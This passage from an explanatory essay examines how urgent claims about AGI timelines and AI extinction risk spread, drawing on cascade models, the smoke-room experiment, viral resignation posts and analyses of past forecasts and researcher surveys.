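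### AI futurism as apocalyptic religion

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, offered a different explanation of why the present seems decisive. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he compared the writings of Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and others with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both, he found people who feel trapped in a flawed world and expect a sudden transformation soon. The ancient believers looked forward to a new kingdom and purified bodies, and the futurists to a world of intelligent machines and minds copied out of their mortal bodies. Geraci also argued that such promises brought robotics researchers prestige and money.

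The resemblance Geraci describes is real, but it doesn't show that the predictions are false. An astronomer who found a large asteroid on course for Earth would also announce a coming catastrophe, a short time to act and a chance of salvation, and people should judge that warning first by checking the orbit. But if people tend to tell such stories whatever the evidence, a story's popularity is poor evidence that it is true. Readers should then give less weight to how many people are alarmed and more to their reasons.

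Critics often dismiss claims about existential risk from AI without estimating how likely the danger is. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes some who say that such claims "sound closer to a religion than research". The paper's main objection to such dismissals, including an editorial in the journal *Nature*, is that they ignore what the claims would mean for managing risks. Deciding how much to spend on a possible danger requires some estimate of its likelihood, which a comparison with religion doesn't provide.

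### What 81 research papers left unstated

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI to find the assumptions behind them. They searched two large databases in September 2024 and found 233 entries. After they removed duplicates and off-topic papers, 81 remained, and at least two of the three researchers read each one.

Most strikingly, almost none of the papers discussed the chips, data centers, investment or politics that AI development depends on, and most treated rising ability as a given. Many moved from today's AI to AGI without defining AGI or explaining how today's AI would lead to it. A considerable share described the loss of control in terms of consciousness or self-awareness, often without showing how a machine could acquire them. An AI could be dangerous without being conscious, so those papers made a harder claim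 than they needed to.

Bareis and colleagues think that some of the papers they reviewed, by describing AGI as arriving suddenly, create the impression of a "kairos window" (from the Greek for the right moment), a brief chance to act before it is too late. Yet the papers do not make clear what signs would show that the moment is near. In one of them, Yudkowsky suggests that clear evidence may appear only within two years of AGI. If he is right, people can't safely wait for proof, but his argument doesn't establish a year by which they must act. Bareis and colleagues add that precise numbers also create pressure to act, because a claim that some measure cuts the risk by a given percentage implies that people ought to adopt it.

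These findings show that many authors left out parts of the argument, not that the missing parts are false. The review covers only English-language papers listed in the two databases, while much of the debate takes place in books and blogs. It also stops before *AI 2027*, which discusses chips, spending and rivalry between the United States and China at length. The review's criticism fits the journals of the time better than the most widely read recent alerts.

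### From an important period to a deadline

Parfit wrote of "the next few centuries", and Karnofsky of one century. If Ord's one-in-six risk were spread evenly over a hundred years, any given five years would carry a risk of about 0.9%. Ord doesn't claim that it is spread evenly, but his figure alone doesn't justify the claim that the next five years will decide everything. When Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 458* (2026) of "living through the singularity", he meant a much shorter period than Parfit, Karnofsky or Ord did.

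A deadline needs a forecast of when the event will happen and a reason why later action would fail. MacAskill gave an argument for such a forecast in a 2025 interview. He expects unusually fast progress toward AGI over the next five to ten years because companies are turning AI from a tiny part of the economy into a large one. They can do that only once, since spending can't outgrow the economy forever. Readers can check this argument against figures for investment and computing power. It is a good reason to think AGI is more likely to arrive in this period than in a later one of the same length, but it doesn't show that AGI will arrive within ten years.

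The second part depends on how slowly people respond. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider a century of technological progress in a decade. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that at that speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day instead of thirteen. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the decisions, thought that with so little time US officials would probably have chosen a more aggressive response. If governments can't keep up, they have to put some safeguards in place beforehand.

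Even then, the chance to act usually shrinks gradually. Take the invented forecaster from the first section, who in early 2025 thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI and 2031 the median. Suppose a treaty takes three years to negotiate. If governments start immediately, the treaty has a 76% chance of being ready before AGI. If they wait until the start of 2028, the chance falls to 51%. A speaker who announced that the chance to act would end in 2027 would be wrong by the forecaster's own numbers, and governments that believed the claim might give up on a treaty that still had an even chance of being ready in time.

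## How do urgent claims spread?

People who hear that a danger is near usually check how others are reacting before they decide what to think. In an experiment published in 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley piped smoke through a vent into a room where students were filling out questionnaires. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. In five of eight groups made up of three real participants, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. If each student had acted independently with a 75% chance of reporting it, somebody would have done so in about 98% of groups.

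The students who stayed said afterward that they had decided it wasn't a fire. They suggested steam, air-conditioning vapor or smog, and two of them thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all of them claimed to have paid little attention to the other people in the room.

### The fire-alarm debate

In 2017 Yudkowsky used this experiment to argue that people would never agree on when to worry about AGI. He pointed out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. He couldn't remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire. He thought people leave because the alarm creates common knowledge of a possible danger. Everyone knows that the others know about it too, so nobody looks foolish for going outside. He predicted that AGI would have no such alarm. People would be able to dispute every sign until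 somebody had AGI running, so anyone waiting for an agreed signal would wait too long.

Yudkowsky supported this with examples from history. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky chose these examples because the experts were wrong, and he admitted that people had also said "fifty years" when flight really was fifty years away. The examples show that an expert's doubts are weak evidence that a technology is distant, but they don't show that AGI is close.

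He also described a panel of famous AI researchers who mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, much more tentatively than before. One said that programs would not reach 80–90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. That forecast appears to have held, though programs passed 90% in 2019, within about a year of the deadline.

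Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but not with his account of alarms. People often ignore real fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants sitting with actors stay even though an alarm is also ringing. When people do go outside, Grace thinks it is often because the noise is unbearable or because someone in authority will be angry if they stay. Someone had to decide in advance that the alarm means "leave". An institution could do the same for AI, and she joked about installing sirens that would go off when GPT-7 was released.

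Grace also pointed out that people have dealt with other risks without such a signal. A few scientists began to worry about chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, others investigated, and several countries banned the chemicals after the US National Academy of Sciences backed the theory in 1976. Concern about recombinant DNA experiments also started with a few people and grew, despite opposition from other scientists. She expected concern about AI to spread in the same way, as one person raises a worry, others look into it, and each person who risks embarrassment by speaking up makes it easier for the next.

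She wasn't sure that the students who stayed in the room were the ones making a mistake. People on their own may overreact, and a group has more information than one person. Since the smoke was harmless, the experiment can't settle this.

The disagreement affects what a worried person should do. Yudkowsky wanted people to start work on making AGI safe without waiting for others to agree. Grace thought that people with good reasons for doing nothing shouldn't change their minds merely because no alarm was coming. She thought they should keep following the evidence and consider that everyone around them might be understating their own concern.

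Yudkowsky has been right so far that no single event would settle the argument. But expressing alarm has become much more respectable. This happened gradually, as Grace expected, and did not require proof that AGI was near. Lichtenberg lists some of the steps. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI researchers, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development.

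### An alarm pulled and withdrawn

*[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) appeared in April 2022 on LessWrong, a forum where people have debated AI risk since the 2000s. "EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. After a week of new papers, including one on Google's language model PaLM, the author put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. The author wanted a mass campaign among AI experts for limits on computing power, and asked whether Karnofsky could start it. The author wasn't worried about raising a false alarm, and expected big changes to be obvious within three years even without a disaster.

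One commenter, who knew some of the movement's leaders, offered to lobby them for any strategy that would work but complained that the post contained no plan. Another thought a successful alarm would most likely lead to hasty bans and shift power from researchers to government agencies. A third suggested that the papers had come out together because of a conference deadline, which would make a busy week weak evidence about the speed of progress, but nobody could find a deadline that fit.

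By April 10, the author had withdrawn the call for action and described the post as "rash and ill-conceived", an expression of exasperation. The author kept the forecast of three to seven years, which covers April 2025 to April 2029, so it is too early to score.

Unlike the group in the smoke-filled room, the commenters weren't calm. One had found the week's progress "pretty upsetting", and another, a machine-learning researcher, had been scared for some time. They objected to the lack of a plan, and their reasons persuaded the author to change course. The author still lost some reputation. In the retraction, the author apologized and advised readers to adjust their view of the author's future opinions, which may have made other people slower to post a warning.

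### When people copy each other's conclusions

Alarm can also grow in a small community because its members trust each other. Two months after the retracted post, Garfinkel wrote in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that he thought a decent number of people were more frightened than they needed to be. He suspected they deferred too much to a few prominent thinkers, some of them through "deference cascades". He didn't explain the term, but an example would be Ben adopting Ann's view because he respects her, and Cara then adopting it because two people she respects agree. Cara has then counted one opinion twice. Garfinkel was most concerned about newcomers, who are especially inclined to defer and may not know how much the experts disagree.

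A commenter on Garfinkel's post, who thought people should defer to Yudkowsky more, replied that the effective altruism community had moved strongly toward Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. He considered this better evidence about Yudkowsky than anything in the post. The shift is good evidence if people examined the arguments, but if they moved because they trusted Yudkowsky, their agreement is no evidence beyond his own opinion. It is hard for an outsider to tell which happened.

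The same commenter distinguished between what people's own reasoning suggests and what they believe after taking everyone else's opinion into account. If people report only the second, others end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring. Someone whose own reasoning suggests a 5% risk, but who settles on 20% after hearing a respected colleague say 40%, should publish both the 5% and the 20%.

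Copying someone else's estimate of AI risk can have large practical effects. Another commenter gave the example of someone who is 99.99% sure that AI will kill everyone. For that person, preventing a pandemic that could cause extinction matters only in the one case in 10,000 where AI doesn't kill everyone first, so the work is worth 10,000 times less. For someone who puts the risk from AI below 50%, the same reasoning cuts the value by less than half.

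### How a crowd can be wrong when everyone is rational

Economists call a run of people copying earlier choices an information cascade. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues explain it in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) with a model in which everyone reasons sensibly and nobody fears embarrassment. Suppose a claim, such as "AGI will arrive within five years", is equally likely to be true or false. People decide one after another whether to endorse or reject it. Each has one private piece of evidence, which points the right way 70% of the time, and can see earlier people's decisions but not their evidence.

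Ann goes first and follows her evidence. Bob sees her choice. If his evidence agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two pieces cancel out, leaving him at 50%, and we can suppose that he then follows his own. So if Ann and Bob both endorse the claim, Carol can infer that both had evidence in favor. Now suppose that Carol's evidence is against. The probability that the claim is true is

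(0.7² × 0.3) / (0.7² × 0.3 + 0.3² × 0.7) = 0.147 / 0.210 = 70%

Carol should therefore endorse the claim, although her own evidence is against it. She would also have endorsed it if her evidence had been in favor, so the next person learns nothing from her choice. Everyone after her is in the same position, so a thousand endorsements contain no more evidence than the first two.

Ann and Bob are both wrong 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time and both right 49% of the time. In the other 42% of cases they disagree, their evidence cancels out, and the next two people start again. Eventually a pair agrees and everyone after them follows, so the probability that the crowd ends up wrong is 9 / (9 + 49), or about 16%. Bikhchandani and colleagues have people toss a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced. Under that rule, the first two are both wrong 19.5% of the time and the crowd ends up wrong about 25%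 of the time, not much below the 30% error rate of one person working alone.

If people published their evidence as well as their conclusions, a group of 25 could side with the majority of the evidence and be wrong less than 2% of the time. Even one person can break a cascade this way. If Carol explains her evidence against the claim, the next person who also has evidence against it will put the claim's probability back at 50% and have no reason to copy the crowd. The comments under the LessWrong post gave reasons, so they were more informative than the same number of signatures on an open letter.

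The calculation is the same if the first two people reject a true claim. If everyone in a field believes that AGI is decades away, they may also have reached that opinion by copying others.

Experts with good evidence of their own can resist a cascade, but they sometimes copy each other's mistakes. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite an experiment in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices even when their own information pointed to a different one. They also cite evidence that patients waiting for a transplant turn down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them.

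### Why did Coxon's warning travel so far?

Most people outside the AI community have little evidence of their own, so they depend more on the warnings that reach them. Four posts on X show how much a warning's reach can vary. One was by Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence and resigned in May 2024. Two were by Sharma and Coxon, who later resigned from Anthropic. The fourth was a February 2026 essay by Matt Shumer, who runs a small AI company. He told people outside the industry that AI could already do his technical work and would soon transform their jobs too.

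| Post | Date | Reported views |
|---|---|---|
| Leike's resignation | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Sharma's resignation | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Shumer's essay | February 2026 | About 80 million |
| Coxon's resignation | September 2026 | Over 100 million within days |

These figures are rough, and they cover different lengths of time. X also counts views, not people, so one user who sees a post three times can add three views. Lichtenberg, who compared the three resignations for Fortune, mistakenly treats Coxon's views as "over 100 million accounts". Still, the counting method can't explain a hundredfold gap between Coxon and Sharma.

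Lichtenberg gives most weight to the public mood, especially the backlash against the data centers that run AI. Data centers weren't a political issue when Hinton left Google in 2023, but polls showed opinion turning against them in February and March 2026. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of that year. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey opposed building data centers rapidly, and 77% worried about electricity prices.

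Shumer's essay is a problem for this explanation. It came out in the same month as Sharma's resignation and got about eighty times as many views, so the public mood can't explain the difference. It also did nearly as well as Coxon's post, even though the backlash hadn't fully developed when the essay came out. Public hostility may have helped Coxon, but a warning could spread widely without it. And people who dislike data centers because of their electricity bills don't necessarily believe that AI will kill them.

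The speaker's rank explains even less about why urgent claims spread. Hinton has a Nobel Prize and Leike had a senior post, while Coxon was a 28-year-old researcher and Shumer didn't work at a leading lab.

The messages differed more than Lichtenberg suggests. He calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but in the sentence he quotes, Leike complains that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" at OpenAI, which a reader could take as a dispute between a company and an employee. Sharma named no particular danger. Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Shumer wrote about the reader's own job. Those two posts spread widely, and in both an ordinary reader could see at once what was supposed to happen and to whom.

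Besides Hubinger, two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Their support made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled employee. It may not explain the post's reach, though, because colleagues are more likely to comment on something that many people are already discussing.

Luck probably played a part as well. In an experiment published in 2006 by the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts, about 14,000 people could listen to 48 unknown songs and download those they liked. The researchers put many of them into eight separate groups and showed them how often others in their group had downloaded each song. One song came first in one group and fortieth in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the success of the rest depended heavily on who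 happened to download them early. A warning may be more likely to spread if it is specific and colleagues vouch for it, but neither guarantees that it will. Four posts are too few to measure how much each factor contributed.

### Does negative wording make people share?

Negativity could explain part of the difference between messages. *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption* (Robertson et al., 2023) analyzed experiments in which the website Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. The data covered about 105,000 headline versions and 370 million displays. For a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%. Since people clicked on about 15 of every 1,000 headlines, that is roughly one extra click per 3,000 displays. Words associated with fear, however, slightly reduced clicks.

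That effect is real but tiny compared with the gap between Coxon and Sharma. Even if it applied each time readers shared a story, ten rounds of sharing would give a total advantage of about a quarter.

Studies of sharing have found larger effects, but their methods were weaker. William Brady and colleagues (2017) examined about 560,000 tweets on gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that was both moral and emotional, such as "greed" or "shame", was associated with about 20% more retweets. They didn't assign the wording at random, so people who use such words may differ in other ways from people who don't. Later researchers did not find the link in every set of tweets they checked.

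Vivid wording may affect how people understand a warning more than how many people see it. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) describes two experiments on probability neglect. In one, people said how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the description was vivid, they offered about the same amount even if the risk was ten times larger. In the other, people asked for about the same payment to accept a 1% chance of a painful but harmless electric shock as to accept a certain shock. If people react to extinction in the same way, Coxon's "could kill us all" would frighten them about as much whether he meant a 1% or a 60% chance.

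### Availability cascades

In an availability cascade, a belief seems more plausible because people keep repeating it, and they repeat it because it seems plausible. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, base the idea on the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. The process usually starts with a striking event. People talk about it, so others think of the danger more easily and talk about it too.

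People repeat the belief for two reasons. Some lack information and reasonably assume that others know more, as Carol does in the model above. Others say what they think will win approval or avoid criticism, whatever they privately believe. As doubters stop speaking up, the belief looks more widely held than it is, which persuades more uninformed people. Either process can also stay within one group, such as a circle of activists.

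Social pressure can suppress alarm as easily as spread it. A researcher who keeps quiet about AI risk for fear of looking hysterical makes the next researcher more reluctant to speak. In a community where alarm is normal, people with doubts keep quiet instead. Knowing what members of either group say in private, or how they would bet, would help in judging whether their agreement counts as evidence.

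Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who try to start such a cascade by drawing attention to a problem and promoting a particular interpretation of it. The term fits both the organizers of open letters about AI and the lobbyists who publicize every failed prediction of doom. Kuran and Sunstein allow that the motives may be selfish, altruistic or both, and they think such campaigns often do good by forcing people to discuss a neglected problem.

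"Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation", by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, uses the panics over Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State built around a chemical waste dump, and Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, as cases where public fear ran ahead of the evidence and led to costly decisions. But its examples also include the American civil rights movement and the campaign against smoking, which does kill people. Kuran and Sunstein proposed giving officials more protection from sudden public demands and setting up a public database of scientific information on risks. Such a database would be harder to compile for extinction from AI than for chemicals like Alar, since there are no past cases to count.

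Lichtenberg applies the theory to Coxon and correctly concludes that the size of Coxon's audience doesn't make his claim more credible than Hinton's or Sharma's. If true and false warnings are equally likely to go viral, learning that one has gone viral shouldn't change the probability that it is true. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Lichtenberg's opening remark that "the wisdom of crowds is speaking loudly". Crowds are wise when their members judge independently, and a hundred million views of one post are far from independent judgments. He also calls the mechanism "non-rational", whereas Kuran and Sunstein stress that it isn't irrational to rely on others when you know little yourself.

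### How a statement becomes an expert consensus

Claims also change as people retell them. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

Less than two weeks later, António Guterres, then the UN secretary-general, cited the warning in a speech proposing new international bodies for AI. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, object that he presented it as the uniform view of experts, although experts disagreed deeply about where AI was heading. This is slightly unfair, because Guterres referred to "these scientists and experts" and never said that all experts agreed. But the passage they quote mentions no dissenters, so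 a listener could easily have thought there were none.

Guterres also strengthened the claim, saying the experts had declared AI "an existential threat to humanity on par with the risk of nuclear war". The signers had said what the world should prioritize but not how large the danger was. Someone who put the risk of extinction at 1% could honestly sign without agreeing that AI was as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

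A mid-2022 AI Impacts survey gives a better picture of expert opinion. It polled researchers who had recently published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. Of those who responded, 48% saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI's long-run effects would be extremely bad, such as human extinction, and the rest thought it less likely. Citing only one of these groups can make the fear seem either universal or fringe among researchers.

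Fisher and Severini think that even a real consensus among AI researchers would deserve less deference than politicians give it. In their view, the disagreement over whether AGI will transform society depends largely on ideas about history and technological change, on which computer scientists have no special authority. Hinton has attributed differences between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and described himself as "mildly depressed". This is a good reason to ask experts for their arguments as well as their conclusions, including researchers who are confident that AGI is far away.

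Critics of alarm also drop qualifications. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an opinion piece for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, changes Coxon's fear that AI "could" kill everyone into a fear that it "will". But Jones has a point when he complains that journalists repeated Coxon's warning and the estimates that followed it, which ranged from 10% to 30%, and seldom asked how anyone had arrived at them.

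### Is the alarm a form of advertising?

Jones accuses Coxon and Hubinger of "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so advertises it. He suspects that some of the warnings are meant to impress investors before the AI companies sell shares to the public, or to bring about regulation that smaller rivals can't afford. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a similar charge in 2023 against company heads who call for regulation. Jones still considers it a serious risk that rogue AI could build biological weapons or attack infrastructure, and he thinks the exaggeration makes people less likely to believe it.

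Coxon anticipated the accusation and wrote in his resignation thread that "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, replies in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that even a sincere warning can help sell the product. Serazio argues that companies hoping for trillion-dollar valuations need investors to believe their technology is extraordinarily powerful, and that a machine that could wipe out civilization "can surely handle some work emails".

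Serazio's own research offers some evidence against the idea that fear sells AI. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they promoted efficiency and empowerment. If companies thought warnings of extinction attracted customers, they would presumably use them in their commercials. Talk of vast power may impress investors more than customers, but Serazio doesn't show that share prices or investment rose after such warnings.

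The people who issue the warnings often ask for things that would hurt the companies. Coxon raised the possibility of a ban and left before his shares vested. Leike publicly accused his employer of neglecting safety. Having staff tell the public that their company is risking people's lives would be a strange way to advertise, particularly when the public already dislikes the industry. The claim that warnings are advertising is more plausible when a chief executive warns of the danger, keeps building the technology and asks for rules that the company already meets.

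The idea also predates AI products, since Good wrote about an ultraintelligent machine in 1965. In 2024 testimony to the US Congress, quoted by Fisher and Severini, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner said that people in policy debates often treat AGI as a fantasy or a "marketing ploy", while scientists and engineers at the big companies pursue it as "an entirely serious goal". Her testimony is evidence that these scientists and engineers are sincere, but it doesn't show whether they will manage to build AGI.

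Money can bias people in either direction. An executive may gain from making AI sound powerful, while an investor such as Andreessen may gain from avoiding regulation. Those interests are a reason to give less weight to what either says without evidence, but they don't make a claim false. Fisher and Severini point out that, regardless of anyone's motives, people who believe AGI will transform the world also have a reason to try to build it first. A warning meant to slow the race may therefore persuade some readers to join it.

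## How accurate have predicted dates for human-level AI been?

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. His deadline passed without this happening, as Yudkowsky's later did. Failed predictions like these are easy to find, but a few famous ones can't show how accurate such predictions usually are.

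Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, researchers at the Singularity Institute, searched the literature from 1950 onward and recorded 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala analyzed the collection in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). To make the dates comparable, Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint when a prediction gave a range, and the year by which human-level AI was given a 50% chance when it gave odds. Some cases took guesswork, since someone who predicts AI "within a hundred years" may not expect it in fifty, the midpoint of that range.

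The predicted dates were often fifty years apart. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which was the most common range. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they showed much the same pattern. One cynical explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but too far away for anyone to catch the mistake during the researcher's career.

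Armstrong and Sotala had expected poor results. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they face the same task repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. People who predict when human-level AI will arrive have neither advantage.

### A spreadsheet error

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the paper's most striking finding, that experts predicted no differently from anyone else, rested on a misread spreadsheet. Armstrong and Sotala both agreed. The column they had used to identify experts recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person was an expert. Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, among others, appeared in both groups. The paper had compared 62 predictions labeled "expert", 34% of which placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, with 33 others, of which 39% did.

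Armstrong then repeated the comparison by occupation. Among predictions by researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 47% of those by futurists, 27% of those by other AI researchers and 13% of those by everyone else. The groups are small, but they seem to differ. We can't tell which group is more accurate, because human-level AI still hasn't arrived.

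*MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, from Grace's organization AI Impacts, describes how staff removed duplicates, survey averages and entries that weren't about human-level AI, which left 65 predictions. People writing before 2000 and people writing later put human-level AI about equally far in the future. If the earlier forecasters had been right, the later ones should have predicted shorter waits, so this casts doubt on the forecasters as a group. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so there was little time for the waits to shrink.

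All six predictions from before 1980 put human-level AI less than 30 years away. The median across all predictions was 30 years, so this would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. These six may not represent what researchers thought at the time. In the early 1970s, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many computer scientists, and most of them did not expect human-level AI by 2014.

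AI Impacts found the same gap in later data, with surveys giving dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people. One would expect this if people with exciting views are more likely to publish them.

### Do people predict AI within their own lifetimes?

Critics sometimes say that futurists predict the technology will arrive just in time to save them from death. This claim is called the Maes-Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Maes reportedly compared the dates people predicted for copying a human mind into a computer with the years in which they would turn seventy and found that the two matched, but nobody kept the data.

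Armstrong and Sotala tested whether people tend to predict human-level AI near the end of their own lives, using 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy. Twelve of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of that death, about 18% would have fallen that close.

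AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a test of whether wishful thinking leads people to predict that AI will arrive in their old age. If it did, the young would predict longer waits than the old, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, which is practically zero. This kind of wishful thinking therefore doesn't explain the dates people give for AI. AI Impacts points out that the pattern might still hold for mind copying, which would save a person from death more directly than human-level AI would.

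### Kurzweil and the company heads

Kurzweil has made more dated predictions than almost anyone, and for decades his main one has been that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029", meaning that judges who exchange text messages with it and with a person will be unable to tell which is which. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that after five-minute conversations, people picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. By that standard, Kurzweil's prediction came true four years early. But his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires two-hour interviews, which are much harder to pass, so the prediction is still open under the bet's stricter terms.

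Kurzweil's other predictions have a mixed record. In 2010 he graded 147 of his forecasts for 2009 and found 86% of them entirely or essentially correct. Armstrong asked volunteers to grade the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and they judged roughly half of those for 2009 correct and most of those for 2019 false. Many of these predictions concerned gadgets and habits, such as how people would use computers, so their accuracy is weak evidence about his date for human-level AI. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, which Armstrong summarized for LessWrong, includes the book as one of five case studies. Its general conclusions are that experts are overconfident and that explicit models do better than experts' unaided judgment.

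Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has pushed back his predicted date as it approached. In 2020 he expected AI to be vastly smarter than humans within five years. In March 2024 he wrote that it would probably be smarter than any single human "next year". *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), an anonymous tracker, marks that forecast as missed. At Davos in January 2026 Musk said AI might reach that level by the end of the year, and no later than 2027.

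Other company heads have made predictions that are harder to prove wrong. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in October 2024 that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer, which no outcome could contradict. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has barely changed his forecast. In 2011 his published estimate for human-level AI had 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average, and in 2023 he still gave even odds that it would arrive by 2028.

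Missing a date by a year or two is also a much smaller error than missing it by decades. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. Readers would have been quite accurate if they had assumed that anything the leaders promised within six months would take six to eighteen months.

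### Why a list of failures cannot measure calibration

Archives of failed AI predictions, such as Boys Who Cried AI, can show that people have been wrong, but not what share of predictions fail. A well-calibrated forecaster who makes a hundred separate forecasts at 70% confidence will be wrong about thirty times, while a badly overconfident one might be wrong seventy times. If an archive publishes only the misses, both forecasters will have long lists of errors, and readers can't tell how many correct forecasts were left out.

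A predicted date for AGI also can't be proved right until AGI exists. Suppose a hundred people each predicted a different year, from 1961 to 2060. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, 66 of them will have been wrong and none right. That record would be the same whether AGI arrives in 2027 or never, so it isn't evidence for or against the 34 later predictions. It does count against people who were confident of an early date.

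People who collect failed AI predictions also tend to leave out correct negative ones. For example, most of the computer scientists Michie surveyed correctly predicted that human-level AI wouldn't arrive by 2014.

As of September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled only five forecasts, one of them correct. It selects "the loudest public predictions", which are usually dramatic, so its 20% success rate can't be applied to AI forecasts in general. The speakers might even have been well calibrated if they had given their claims a 20% chance, but most sounded far more certain.

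A fair test needs questions chosen before anyone knew the answers, and forecasts from people who took part for reasons other than having something exciting to say.

### Asking thousands of researchers

The surveys of AI researchers that Grace and her colleagues ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023 come closer to that. To avoid attracting mainly people with strong opinions, they invited about 20,000 people in 2023, described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered payment, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. About 15% took part. Grace ran another survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

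The researchers gave dates for two versions of human-level AI. In one, unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the other, machines can do the same for every occupation. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report these combined forecasts:

| Survey | Respondents | Every task: 50% likely by | Every occupation: 50% likely by |
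|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date for tasks hardly changed in six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in a single year, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet the surveyed researchers put the date for occupations 69 to 104 years after the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is that people answering about occupations had just considered surgeons and truck drivers, and had been asked to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated.

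A smaller change of wording also affected the predicted dates. In 2023, some people were asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task, and their answers put it 17 years away. Others were asked for the chance for certain years, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that the published dates also depend on how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. A headline such as "experts expect human-level AI in 2047" therefore leaves out several choices, any of which could move the date by years.

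*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats these wording effects as a serious weakness of expert surveys. The effects suggest that many respondents had no settled view and formed one on the spot.

### How the surveys' milestones turned out

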